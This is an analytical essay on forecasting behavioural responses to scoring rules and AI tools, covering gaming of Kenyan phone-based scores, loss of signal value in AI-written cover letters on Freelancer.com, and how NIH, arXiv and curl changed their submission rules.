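Some of these comparisons use small evaluation samples. For income alone, the disclosed rules have 90 and 74 person-weeks of data, and the difference of $0.19 between them could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Across all eight characteristics there are 1,246 and 1,298 person-weeks, and the difference of $0.51 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). This larger difference persists when Björkegren and colleagues leave out anyone the app had previously paid for one of the behaviours in the rule. But they chose the characteristics partly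 because the two rules differed for them, so the benefit in a typical application may be smaller. Phone use also explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's incomes, so most of the error in the table would be there without any gaming.

### Guessing the costs instead

Few organisations will run a months-long experiment before they deploy a score, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The correlation between the predicted and measured costs of changing a behaviour was only 0.30. For seven behaviours used in the rules for income and intelligence, the respondents' answers implied that the hardest to change was about 1.5 times as costly as the easiest, while the experiment found a ratio of about 100.

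Even these guesses helped in one of the two cases the team simulated. When the rule for predicting income was disclosed, the predicted error was $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for one based on guessed costs and $3.59 for one based on measured costs, so guessing the costs gave about four-fifths of the improvement that measuring them did. The guesses made no useful difference for a rule that predicted intelligence.

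A cruder approach is to drop the features that are easiest to change. When the team restricted the ordinary income rule to the half of the behaviours that were hardest to change, its predicted error fell to $3.60, almost as low as with the full method. The same restriction slightly raised the error of the intelligence rule because it removed useful information. In simulations based on the measured costs of changing each behaviour, repeated retraining brought performance close to the adjusted rule's after about four rounds, but performance then declined. For intelligence, it ended up worse than before the retraining began.

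These comparisons all use the same behavioural model that overpredicted how much people gamed the score in the field, so they probably overstate what any of the remedies would save, and are more useful for ranking them. For income, an analyst with no budget for an experiment could drop the most easily changed behaviours from the score and expect most of the benefit.

The survey also revealed a weakness in the quadratic cost function. One respondent noticed that a payment of 2 cents per second for phone calls would make it worthwhile to call a friend and leave the line open all day. The function would not predict this, because it assumes that each extra minute is harder to add than the last. The respondent assumed that calls cost 4 cents a minute, so every minute would earn $1.20 for the same 4 cents.

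### What people believe the score rewards

The formula for the best response uses the rule's true weights, but people can respond only to the weights they believe it has. In the Kenyan experiment, 75 per cent of the estimated effects were in the rewarded direction when people saw the rule. When people were told only which characteristic the app was trying to detect, 61 per cent were in the opposite direction. For example, people who tried to look like high earners without seeing the rule sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, although the ordinary rule rewarded the reverse. The individual estimates for income are too noisy to be conclusive, but the overall pattern suggests that people acted on mistaken beliefs about what the app rewarded.

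People can also change how they present themselves simply because they expect an AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with over 13,000 participants. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than those who expected a human. The paper calls this the *AI assessment effect* and attributes it to a belief that AI values analytical qualities. An employer who switches from human to automated screening could therefore get different answers from the same applicants even if the criteria stay the same, and a forecast based on those criteria would miss the change.

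A cutoff chosen to offset gaming works only if good borrowers know how far they must inflate their scores. Applicants' mistaken beliefs about the cutoff can therefore be as costly to the bank as mistaken estimates of manipulation costs. Suppose the bank commits to its optimal cutoff of 0.8 but keeps it secret. If applicants believe it is 0.9, those between 0.5 and 0.6 think they cannot reach it and do not inflate their scores, so the bank rejects 10 per cent of all applicants even though they would have repaid. If applicants believe it is 0.7, those who inflate stop at 0.7. The bank then rejects everyone with a true score below 0.8, and the share wrongly rejected rises to 30 per cent.

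Some people respond by not applying. If an application costs 0.1 in time and fees, and everyone knows the cutoff is 0.8, good borrowers between 0.5 and 0.6 do not apply, because applying and inflating their scores would together cost more than the loan is worth to them. The bank's records would show no errors, since these people never appear in them. The bank should lower its cutoff to 0.7, but it can discover this only by asking people who did not apply or by trying a lower cutoff.

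An analyst therefore first needs to establish what people will know about the rule. In Kenya, behaviour from the unpaid weeks better predicted how well different rules would do when they were hidden, while the model of gaming was more accurate when people could see them. People may discover a hidden rule, as the lender with the SIM-card fraudster found, so an analyst can make both forecasts and treat the date of discovery as a separate uncertainty.

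### Gaming and real improvement

An applicant who pays off a credit card to raise their score may also become more likely to repay the next loan, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier draft of the Kenyan study, calls this productive manipulation and gives the example of an exam that leads students to learn the subject. Some researchers have proposed using only features that affect the outcome, so that any effort people make is useful. Such a rule may predict less well, because it ignores features that help predict the outcome but don't cause it.

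The distinction changes the bank's best cutoff. Let r be the share of each added point that is a real improvement. An applicant of quality q who raises their score to the cutoff t then has a true quality of q + r(t − q). The last applicant to find this worthwhile starts at t − 0.3 and ends at t − 0.3 + 0.3r. For that person to be just good enough to repay, the cutoff has to be

t = 0.8 − 0.3r

If the effort is pure gaming (r = 0), the best cutoff is 0.8, as before, and half of all applicants get loans. If a third of the effort is real, the best cutoff is 0.7 and 60 per cent get loans. If all of it is real, the best cutoff is 0.5. The 30 per cent of applicants who would have defaulted under pure gaming become good borrowers, and the bank can lend to 80 per cent of applicants without error. A bank that assumed pure gaming and set the cutoff at 0.8 would discourage these people from improving.

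Gaming can make a score more accurate without improving anyone if the people the organisation wants find gaming easier than others do, as in a signalling equilibrium. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 after people responded, because those with better outcomes could change the feature more easily. A rule adjusted to exploit this had an error of 10.4. When people with better outcomes found the feature harder to change, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1 and the adjusted rule's was 29.5. An analyst therefore needs to know who can change a feature easily, as well as how hard it is to change on average. The Kenyan experiment could not test whether people really improved, because it judged every rule by characteristics they already had, such as the income they reported at the start.

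The bank cannot tell from scores alone which of these cases applies. At a cutoff of 0.5, it sees the same cluster of applicants at exactly 0.5 whether they have gamed the score or become better borrowers. It finds out when the loans fall due, because everyone who reached the cutoff by gaming defaults and everyone who really improved repays. Before deployment, the bank could estimate r with a small trial. It would offer randomly chosen applicants a reward for raising their scores, lend to them and to a comparison group on the same terms, and compare how many in each group repay.

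## Forecasting what happens when AI makes applications easy to write

Employers used to learn something from a carefully written job application because good workers could write one more easily than poor workers could. AI writing tools can remove that difference. Data from Freelancer.com, an online job market, allow a rare comparison between a forecast of the effects and what happened. One pair of economists used data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which cover letters are uninformative. Another team measured what changed after the platform gave many of its workers an AI writing tool.

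### Spence's signalling model

The theory comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), whose main example is education. An employer cannot tell which applicants will produce work worth 2 and which will produce work worth 1. Applicants can acquire any amount of education y, which costs the less productive y and the more productive y/2. In this example, education does not raise anyone's output.

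Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Applicants then choose either y* or nothing, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. The less productive choose nothing if

1 > 2 − y*, or y* > 1

and the more productive choose y* if

2 − y*/2 > 1, or y* < 2

Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore gives a signalling equilibrium, and the employer's beliefs turn out to be correct. If y* is 1.5, a more productive worker earns 2 and spends 0.75, for a payoff of 1.25. A less productive worker who met the standard would be left with 0.5, so they accept a wage of 1.

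A cover letter can work in the same way, with y as the degree to which the applicant has tailored it to the job. Let each unit of tailoring cost a₁ for the less productive and a₂ for the more productive. The condition becomes

1/a₁ < y* < 1/a₂

Suppose AI cuts both costs by 90 per cent, to 0.1 and 0.05. A letter that meets the old standard of 1.5 now costs a less productive worker only 0.15 and raises their wage by 1, so everybody writes one. In principle the employer could restore the signal by raising the standard to 15, which would again cost the more productive workers 0.75. But a short job advertisement limits how closely anyone can tailor a letter to it. If that limit is 10, no standard separates the two groups. If letters cost nothing, no standard would separate them even without a limit. The signal also fails if AI makes letters cost the same for both groups, because the condition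 requires a₂ to be less than a₁.

The employer then pays everyone the average productivity, 2 − q, where q is the share of less productive workers. If q is 0.5, the wage is 1.5 and every worker is better off than before, including the more productive, who no longer have to signal. If q is 0.8, the wage is 1.2, so the less productive gain 0.2 and the more productive lose 0.05. In both cases, losing the signal leaves output unchanged because the employer hires everybody. When dozens of people compete for one job, losing the signal also changes who gets hired, and the theory alone does not determine whether there is a net gain.

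Applicants could still have to send letters even after the letters stop being informative. Spence showed that if an employer treats a missing signal as proof of low productivity, everyone may keep sending the signal even though it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

Whether AI makes selection worse also depends on what the letters revealed before AI. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in theory that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. A decrease is plausible if, for example, letters used to give applicants with fluent English an advantage for a job that requires only good code. In the paper's experiments, where the researchers knew each candidate's real expertise, access to AI increased screening errors by the equivalent of 4 to 9 per cent.

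### What letters revealed before ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they attracted between January 2021 and July 2024. Employers on the platform post short remote jobs, and each applicant submits a price and a letter. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

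Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter on nine criteria to measure how well it fitted the job. Five criteria, which counted double, covered customisation, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The total ran from 0 to 18. If a letter was more than 96 per cent identical to another by the same worker, they set its customisation scores to zero. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and their application, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release.

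In that period, raising a letter's score by one standard deviation (a typical difference between letters) improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by about $26. The same worker's letters scored higher when they spent longer on the application, so a good letter indicated effort. Among workers who were hired, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating.

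Both links weakened after ChatGPT. Letters written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, and the AI-tool letters that took longer scored lower. In the data from late March 2024 onwards, a one-standard-deviation improvement in score was worth about $15. Scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted how well the job would go. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could not observe it.

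### Inferring abilities from applications

These reduced-form results do not show whom employers would hire if letters were useless. Suppose that workers who write better letters also ask for more money. If they ask for more only because their letters prove their worth, they could cut their prices and still get work. But they may instead have better uses for their time, and then they would lose jobs to cheaper workers. To distinguish these explanations, Galdin and Silbert estimated a structural model of the pre-ChatGPT market.

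In the model, a worker chooses a price b and an effort e to maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e²/(2 × exp(a))

P is the chance of getting the job, c is the least the worker would accept for doing it, and a is ability. More able workers find effort less burdensome, as Spence's theory requires. Galdin and Silbert estimated P by simulating many competitions from the data, then found the values of c and a that would make each worker's actual choices best responses.

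An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A worker asks for $100 and has a 4 per cent chance of getting the job. Each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.08 percentage points. The price is the best choice only if the worker's profit from the job is 0.04/0.0008 = $50, so c must be $50. Suppose another minute of effort would raise the chance by half a percentage point. That minute is worth 0.005 × 50 = 25 cents, and at the best choice it must also cost 25 cents:

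e/exp(a) = 0.25

A worker who stops after one minute must have exp(a) = 4. A worker who faces the same odds but stops after two minutes must have exp(a) = 8, so the model implies that this worker is more able.

Galdin and Silbert next estimated what employers believed about workers' ability. They assumed that employers knew the average ability of workers with a given letter score, within each of 56 groups defined by country, reputation and how soon the worker arrived at the job post. A strong preference for good letters could mean either that employers care a lot about ability or that they think letters reveal a lot about it. Estimating beliefs separately let Galdin and Silbert distinguish these explanations and measure how employers trade ability against price. Employers valued an increase of one standard deviation in ability at about $52.

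The weakest part of the method is that it defines ability as whatever makes it easier for a worker to put effort into an application. A mediocre worker with plenty of spare time might spend longer on applications and look able. However, among workers who got the job, estimated ability predicts whether they completed it with a five-star rating, and the model did not use those ratings to estimate ability.

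The forecast depends mainly on two estimates. The 56 groups account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability, so an employer who ignores the letters has little else to distinguish good workers from bad. More able workers also tend to have higher costs, although the correlation is only 0.19.

### A simulated market without informative letters

In the counterfactual, AI makes writing effortless for everybody and changes nothing else. Anyone can then write a perfectly customised letter, so employers ignore letters and judge each worker by price and by the average ability of their group. Workers choose new prices in response, and the simulation computes the resulting equilibrium.

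Employers hire workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The changes also depend on workers' costs:

| Change in how often employers hire them | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Able workers with high costs lose the most because they relied on letters to justify their prices. The largest percentage gain goes to workers with low ability and high costs, whom employers very rarely hired before. If able workers tended to have lower costs, employers would have hired many of them for their lower prices anyway, and the losses would have been much smaller.

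The average winning bid, which is the price the employer agrees to pay, falls by 5 per cent, from $108.02 to $102.68. The share of job posts that lead to a hire falls by 1.5 per cent, from 40.9 to 40.2 per cent. Employers end up slightly better off, by less than 1 per cent, because lower prices more than make up for worse workers. Workers' combined payoffs fall by 4 per cent even though they save the effort of writing. Total surplus, the sum of everyone's payoffs, falls by 1 per cent. The simulation therefore predicts small changes in the market's totals and large changes in who gets the work, which an analyst who watched only the totals could easily miss.

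### What changed after the platform launched its tool

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Only workers on its more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who did. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) examined 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs from three months before the launch to five months after it. The jobs involved internet marketing or PHP, a programming language for websites. Of the workers with access, 65 per cent used the tool at least once, and it helped to write 16.8 per cent of all letters after the launch.

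Cui and colleagues scored tailoring from 0 to 1 by how much vocabulary the letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. Using difference-in-differences, they found that access to the tool raised a worker's average tailoring by 19 per cent. The gain was smaller for workers who had previously written well-tailored letters, so the tool narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers.

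Employers often contact a few applicants privately before choosing one, and the study calls this contact a callback. Before the launch, a 0.1 increase in tailoring was associated with a 0.37 percentage point increase in the chance of a callback. After the launch, the associated increase was 0.18 percentage points, which is 52 per cent smaller. The association between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

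Employers apparently trusted all letters less, as they should if they cannot tell which ones took effort. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the platform's tool, and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. The advantage of better-tailored letters also shrank across the whole range. If employers had kept the same standards and only wanted letters to pass some minimum level, and AI had lifted most letters above it, tailoring would have stopped mattering only beyond that level.

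The change began within a month of the launch. It was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before (51 per cent) than among those who had not (28.5 per cent). Few employers hire often enough to learn from their own mistakes, so the experienced ones may simply have noticed that the letters looked different.

Employers also relied more on reputation, which the platform summarises in a score based on past work and reviews. The link between this score and callbacks grew by 22 per cent, but its link with offers did not change significantly. Similarly, in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators' demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks, rose by about 6 to 9 per cent when candidates could use AI.

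Despite all this, Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Average bids and average winning bids also stayed about the same.

### Comparing the simulation with the launch

| | Simulation with free writing for all | Measured after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a tailored letter | None, by assumption | Link with callbacks down 52%; link with offers gone |
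| Reliance on reputation | Hiring of workers with high reputations up 2% | Link with callbacks up 22% |
| Average winning bid | Down 5% | No visible change |
| Share of jobs that lead to a hire | Down 1.5% | No visible change |
| Hiring of the most able fifth | Down 19% | Not measured |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% | Not measured |
| Total surplus | Down 1% | Not measured |

The first row is evidence for Spence's theory, which predicts that a signal loses value when it becomes easy for everybody to produce. It also makes the simulation's starting assumption, that letters would become useless, more plausible, but it does not test the results Galdin and Silbert calculated from that assumption. The shift towards reputation is closer to a successful prediction, at least in its direction. The two percentages in that row measure different things, so their sizes are not comparable.

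The market had not reached the limit that the simulation describes. Most letters after the launch did not come from the platform's tool, and tailoring still had some influence on callbacks. Even in 2024, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data were willing to pay something for a better letter. Galdin and Silbert also found that the value of a good letter began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before the platform launched its tool. The 52 per cent fall therefore starts from a level that AI had probably already lowered, and may understate the total effect.

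Cui and colleagues did not find the changes in hiring and winning bids that the simulation predicts, but their study could easily have missed the fall in hiring. If the market had moved halfway to the limit and the effects were proportional (a strong assumption), the share of jobs that led to a hire would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points. The study plots this share for about 107,000 jobs, of which roughly 40,000 would have come before the launch. With samples of that size, chance alone typically changes the difference between the two periods by about 0.3 points.

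The prediction about winning bids is easier to test. Half of the simulated fall would be 2.5 per cent, which is about two and a half times the typical chance difference if winning bids vary about as much as bids in general. No fall is visible, which is mild evidence against the predicted size, or against the assumption that half the loss of information produces half the effect. Employers may also have avoided much of the loss by paying more attention to reputation. The simulation allows them to fall back on reputation, but not to seek evidence they had previously ignored, for example by interviewing applicants more thoroughly.

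In Galdin and Silbert's own data, which extend ten months further, the average winning bid did fall, from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it. The share of jobs that led to a hire fell by 3 per cent. The 4.6 per cent drop in winning bids is close to the simulated 5 per cent, but it is weak support for the model. Applications per job more than doubled between the two periods, which could have lowered prices even if letters had stayed as informative. AI may also have changed the jobs themselves, which the simulation holds fixed. The two studies also cover different mixes of work. Both include PHP jobs, but only Cui and colleagues include marketing, and only Galdin and Silbert restrict jobs by budget.

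The most important prediction, that employers would hire fewer high-ability workers, remains untested. Researchers can't just repeat the original method on newer data, because it relies on the effort people put into letters to estimate their ability, and with AI the quality of a letter no longer reflects that effort. But many workers applied both before and after ChatGPT. Researchers could use the earlier applications to estimate these workers' ability, then check whether those with higher estimates now get less work than similar workers with lower ones. If hiring fell among the most able workers but not among the least able, that would support the forecast even if total hiring stayed the same.

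### The effect on newcomers

A newcomer to the platform has no reviews, so a good letter is one of the few ways to stand out. Estimates by Cui and colleagues suggest that this became harder after the launch. Before it, a worker whose reputation score was 0.1 lower than a rival's needed 0.16 more tailoring than the rival to have the same chance of a callback. Afterward, the worker needed 0.41 more than the rival, or about three standard deviations. These figures are only illustrative because they are based on correlations, which may not reflect causal effects.

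The simulation also predicts that newcomers will lose work. Employers hire people with no previous jobs on the platform 6.7 per cent less often, and those with low reputations 7.5 per cent less often, while hiring of people with high reputations rises by 2.2 per cent. A newcomer would have to charge far less to compete, because employers in the model would pay on average about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an equally able newcomer, and the typical winning bid is only slightly above $100.

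Newcomers may be willing to work for almost nothing to get their first reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that over a quarter of workers have negative costs, meaning they would pay to get the job. They attribute this to the value of building a reputation, which their model leaves out because it treats each job in isolation. The omission could bias the forecast for newcomers in either direction. Newcomers who cut their prices further would lose fewer jobs than the model predicts, but with each job they lose, they also miss a review that would have helped them get the next one.

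Neither study reports whether employers hired fewer newcomers after AI arrived. A study of freelancers described by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that AI can help newcomers. In fields where AI can do much of the work, clients place less value on credentials and reputation, and more work goes to cheaper, less experienced people. This is compatible with the simulation, which assumes that AI changes only the letters. If AI also helps a beginner do the job nearly as well as an expert, employers have less reason to look for an expert. An analyst forecasting what happens to newcomers in a given occupation therefore has to estimate how much AI helps with both the work and the application.

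Newcomers may fare worse in other labour markets than on Freelancer.com, where employers could switch to relying on reviews already on the screen. Cui and colleagues point out that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have no comparable record. An employer who stops hiring newcomers may also never discover that some of them were good. Spence described this kind of self-confirming belief in 1973.

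## Forecasting how institutions change their rules

Employers on Freelancer.com responded individually to AI-written letters, by giving them less weight. A grant funder or a scientific archive usually changes a rule that applies to everyone. An analyst can model such an institution as a player that has limited staff and moves some time after the public has responded to AI. The public then responds to the new rule, so the forecast has to cover at least one more move.

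### A model of grant applications

Suppose a funder awards 100 grants a year, and a grant is worth 500 hours of effort to whoever wins it. All applicants are identical, and an application costs c hours to prepare. The funder in effect picks winners at random, an extreme version of the loss of information in cover letters. With N applications, each has a 100/N chance of winning. People keep entering until the expected gain equals the cost:

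500 × 100/N = c, so N = 50,000/c

Suppose 1,000 people apply when an application takes 50 hours, and 5,000 apply when AI cuts that to 10 hours. Applicants spend 50,000 hours in total either way, so AI leaves them no better off. But if each application takes 5 hours to review, total review time rises from 5,000 hours to 25,000.

Total effort stays the same only if the number of grants is fixed and enough people can apply. If only 3,000 researchers were eligible and each could apply once, they would all apply, spend 30,000 hours in total and each gain about 7 hours on average. The assumption of random selection is less important. A researcher should apply if their chance of winning is above c/500, however the funder chooses. AI lowers that threshold from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which brings in people whose chances are between those two figures, and their applications may take as long to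 review as a likely winner's.

The longer a funder waits to change its rules, the longer its backlog takes to clear. Suppose reviewers can handle 2,000 applications a year, while the number arriving grows steadily from 2,000 in the first year to 5,000 in the fourth as researchers adopt AI. By the end of the third year, 3,000 applications are waiting. If the funder then adopts a rule that cuts new applications to 1,000 a year, the backlog clears in three years. If it acts one year later, the backlog is 6,000 and takes six years to clear. Reviewers could avoid a backlog by spending 2 hours on each application instead of 5, but their choices would then be closer to random, which would give weak applicants more reason to apply.

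### The funder's options

The table compares the main responses once an application takes 10 hours. It assumes AI reviewers cut human reading time to 1 hour per application, and the tougher signal requires 40 hours of work that AI cannot shorten, such as collecting pilot data.

| Response | Applications | Applicants' hours | Reviewers' hours | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | Reviewers |
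| Cap of one each, 5,000 people applying once | 5,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | Reviewers |
| Cap of one each, 1,000 people applying five times | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Researchers with several good ideas |
| Fee worth 40 hours | 1,000 | 10,000, plus fees worth 40,000 | 5,000 | Applicants with little money |
| AI reviewers | 5,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Applicants whom the software misjudges |
| Tougher signal | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | Applicants, and whoever verifies the signal |
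| Closing the channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everyone who would have won, and anyone their work would have helped |

A cap can therefore solve the problem or do nothing, depending on whether the extra applications come from more people or from the same people applying more often. (The third row also assumes that nobody else is eligible. Otherwise newcomers would take the places that the cap frees.)

The fee and the tougher signal both bring applications back to 1,000, but the signal uses up 40,000 hours of work, while the fee transfers the same value to the funder. If the funder spends that money on more grants, their number rises to 500 and applications return to 5,000, since a 10 per cent chance of winning 500 hours is again worth the 10 hours of work plus the fee. Paying reviewers with it avoids this. Economists propose corrective taxes for automation, and by the same logic the fee would be worth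 only the 5 hours of review that each application requires. This fee does not cover a second externality, the drop in everyone else's chance of winning when someone new applies, so it would still leave 3,333 applications.

The funder could also make winning less attractive. Cutting the value of each grant from 500 hours to 100 would bring applications back to 1,000 without any screening.

Reviewers may adopt AI before anyone changes the rules. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to a major machine-learning conference in late 2025.

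### Limits on applications and papers

In August 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of medical research, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, starting with the September deadline (NIH, 2025). It had evidence that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. But it noted that relatively few people submit more than six a year. Although the cap stops extreme cases, it therefore cannot reduce the total much unless those few people submit a large share of all applications.

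A larger test began on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latest month's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so an author with three papers has a reason to hold back the weakest.

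The entry model implies that an analyst should first ask where the extra papers come from. Contaldi did this for mathematics, the field with the largest increase, leaving out papers also listed under computer science:

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 |
| Different authors | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 |

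About two-thirds of the growth (measured in logarithms) came from the larger number of authors, and only 18 per cent from authors writing more papers each. Contaldi therefore expected the cap to reduce volume only modestly. It could have affected at most 23.5 per cent of the September 2026 papers, because the rest had no author with three or more papers that month. The limit applies to the person who submits, so the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would avoid it by having members take turns submitting. Single authors cannot do that, and their share of mathematics papers had risen from 29 to 37 per cent.

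The forecast looks right so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at about 42,000, 4 per cent more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays. The cap may still have had an effect. Mathematics submissions were 79 per cent above the previous year's level in August and 108 per cent above it in September, so October's total might have been higher still without the cap. The cap covers every field, so there is no comparison group with which to measure its effect.

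The archive also shows the limits of the simple formula. Contaldi had an AI agent do most of the work on his own paper, and a full draft took 3.75 hours instead of at least a working week. If the time needed for every paper had fallen that much, N = 50,000/c would predict about ten times as many papers, but even in mathematics the number only doubled. Perhaps few researchers work this way yet, or a shortage of ideas worth writing up now limits the number of papers. The formula also assumes a fixed number of prizes, which preprints don't have.

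### Tougher signals and penalties

arXiv had tried other rules first. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that computer scientists could post review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. This moves the work of checking to the reviewers of those journals and conferences.

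*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined the reasoning behind the rule. Review papers did contain a higher share of AI-generated text than other papers, but they were so few that excluding them would save moderators little time. The rule would also affect fields very unevenly, blocking nearly half of the papers in the category Computers & Society, compared with 3 per cent in Computer Vision.

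Since 21 January 2026, first-time posters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs the archive's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. An endorsement is a signal in Spence's sense if competent researchers can get one more easily than others. People with connections can also get one more easily, so the rule makes posting harder for capable newcomers who have none.

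Growth accelerated at about the time this rule took effect. People who had already posted in the same section were exempt and may have posted more often, so the acceleration does not show that newcomers got around the rule.

In May 2026 arXiv added a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked. References to non-existent papers are one example of the evidence required (CERN Courier, 2026). Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Authors can avoid the ban by checking their references, which takes far less time than writing a paper, so the ban should reduce careless errors more than the number of submissions.

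NIH likewise barred applications that AI has substantially written. If it detects AI use after making an award, it can withhold money or terminate the grant. The University of California, San Francisco, now requires its researchers to certify that their applications comply, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. Certification deters people only if they are likely to be penalized for a false certificate. The software project curl discovered this when it asked people who reported security flaws to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning them did not help much either, because they could open a new account the next day.

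### Ending rewards and closing the channel

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installed copies at perhaps thirty billion. From 2019, people who reported security flaws in it could earn a reward, and 87 confirmed flaws earned them over $100,000 in total. More than 15 per cent of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as AI-written reports of imaginary flaws poured in. With an average reward of about $1,150, a 5 per cent chance of being right was worth some $57. That is poor pay for a day's work but good pay for half an hour with a chatbot.

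The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Stenberg had considered charging a small fee instead, but decided against it because handling international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would deter some people with real findings.

Reports fell sharply within weeks. However, curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for such reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub, so either the move or the end of payments may have caused the drop. In March it returned to HackerOne without the rewards. By May it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. A forecast that ending payments would keep volume down would have been accurate for about a month.

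The new reports were much better. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, puts the share confirmed at 15 to 16 per cent. With twice as many reports and at least three times the share confirmed, there were at least six times as many reports of real flaws. Ending rewards could deter people who invented flaws for money, but better AI had made real flaws easier to find, and people had reasons other than money to report them.

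This also breaks the entry model's assumption that every application takes equally long to process. A false report only needs checking, but a real flaw also needs a repair and a public notice. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that a single release in October would fix 22 flaws.

The maintainers closed the channel for July 2026. They received about one report, sent to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. They caught up on other work and were so relieved that Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long time. The risk was to users, who would have to wait longer for fixes to any flaw found that month. In August, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited, but he thought it unlikely. He also noted that reports to other projects' security teams had not slowed during the pause.

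Closing for a month only postpones reports, and large numbers kept arriving into the autumn. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* describes the next rule, which since 26 October has required people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Over 90 per cent of recent submissions would fall under this rule. The project gains helpers, but attackers can now read about a flaw before users get the fix.

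### Why timing and form are hard to predict

| Institution | Pressure | Rule | Delay | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Over 40 applications from one researcher in a round | Six per researcher per year | 32 months after ChatGPT's release | NIH expected few researchers to be affected |
| arXiv | Submissions doubled in two years | Two papers per submitter per month | 8 to 10 months after growth accelerated | 4 per cent more papers in the first month |
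| curl | Share of real flaws down from over 15 to under 5 per cent | No more rewards | 13 months after the start of 2025 | Reports fell, then reached twice the 2025 rate |
| curl | Twice as many reports, many of them correct | Channel closed for a month | About 4 months after the surge began | Almost no reports during the closure |

The delays depend heavily on which starting date the analyst chooses. arXiv's cap came at most 10 months after growth accelerated, by Contaldi's estimate, but 46 months after ChatGPT's release. Neither figure would have helped much in predicting the cap, since nobody knew in advance when AI would become good enough to cause the surge.

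Even once the surge has begun, it is hard to forecast when an institution will change its rules. Suppose a new rule would save the grant funder's reviewers 20,000 hours a year but take F hours to introduce, including consultation, new software and dealing with complaints. The funder should act if it expects the surge to last more than F/20,000 years. An analyst can estimate the 20,000 from application counts, but F and the funder's opinion of how long the surge will last both depend on internal politics. The threshold is half a year if F is 10,000 but three years if F is 60,000, in which case the funder may reasonably wait to see whether the surge lasts. A few maintainers can agree to close curl's reporting channel far more easily than a large public body can rewrite its rules.

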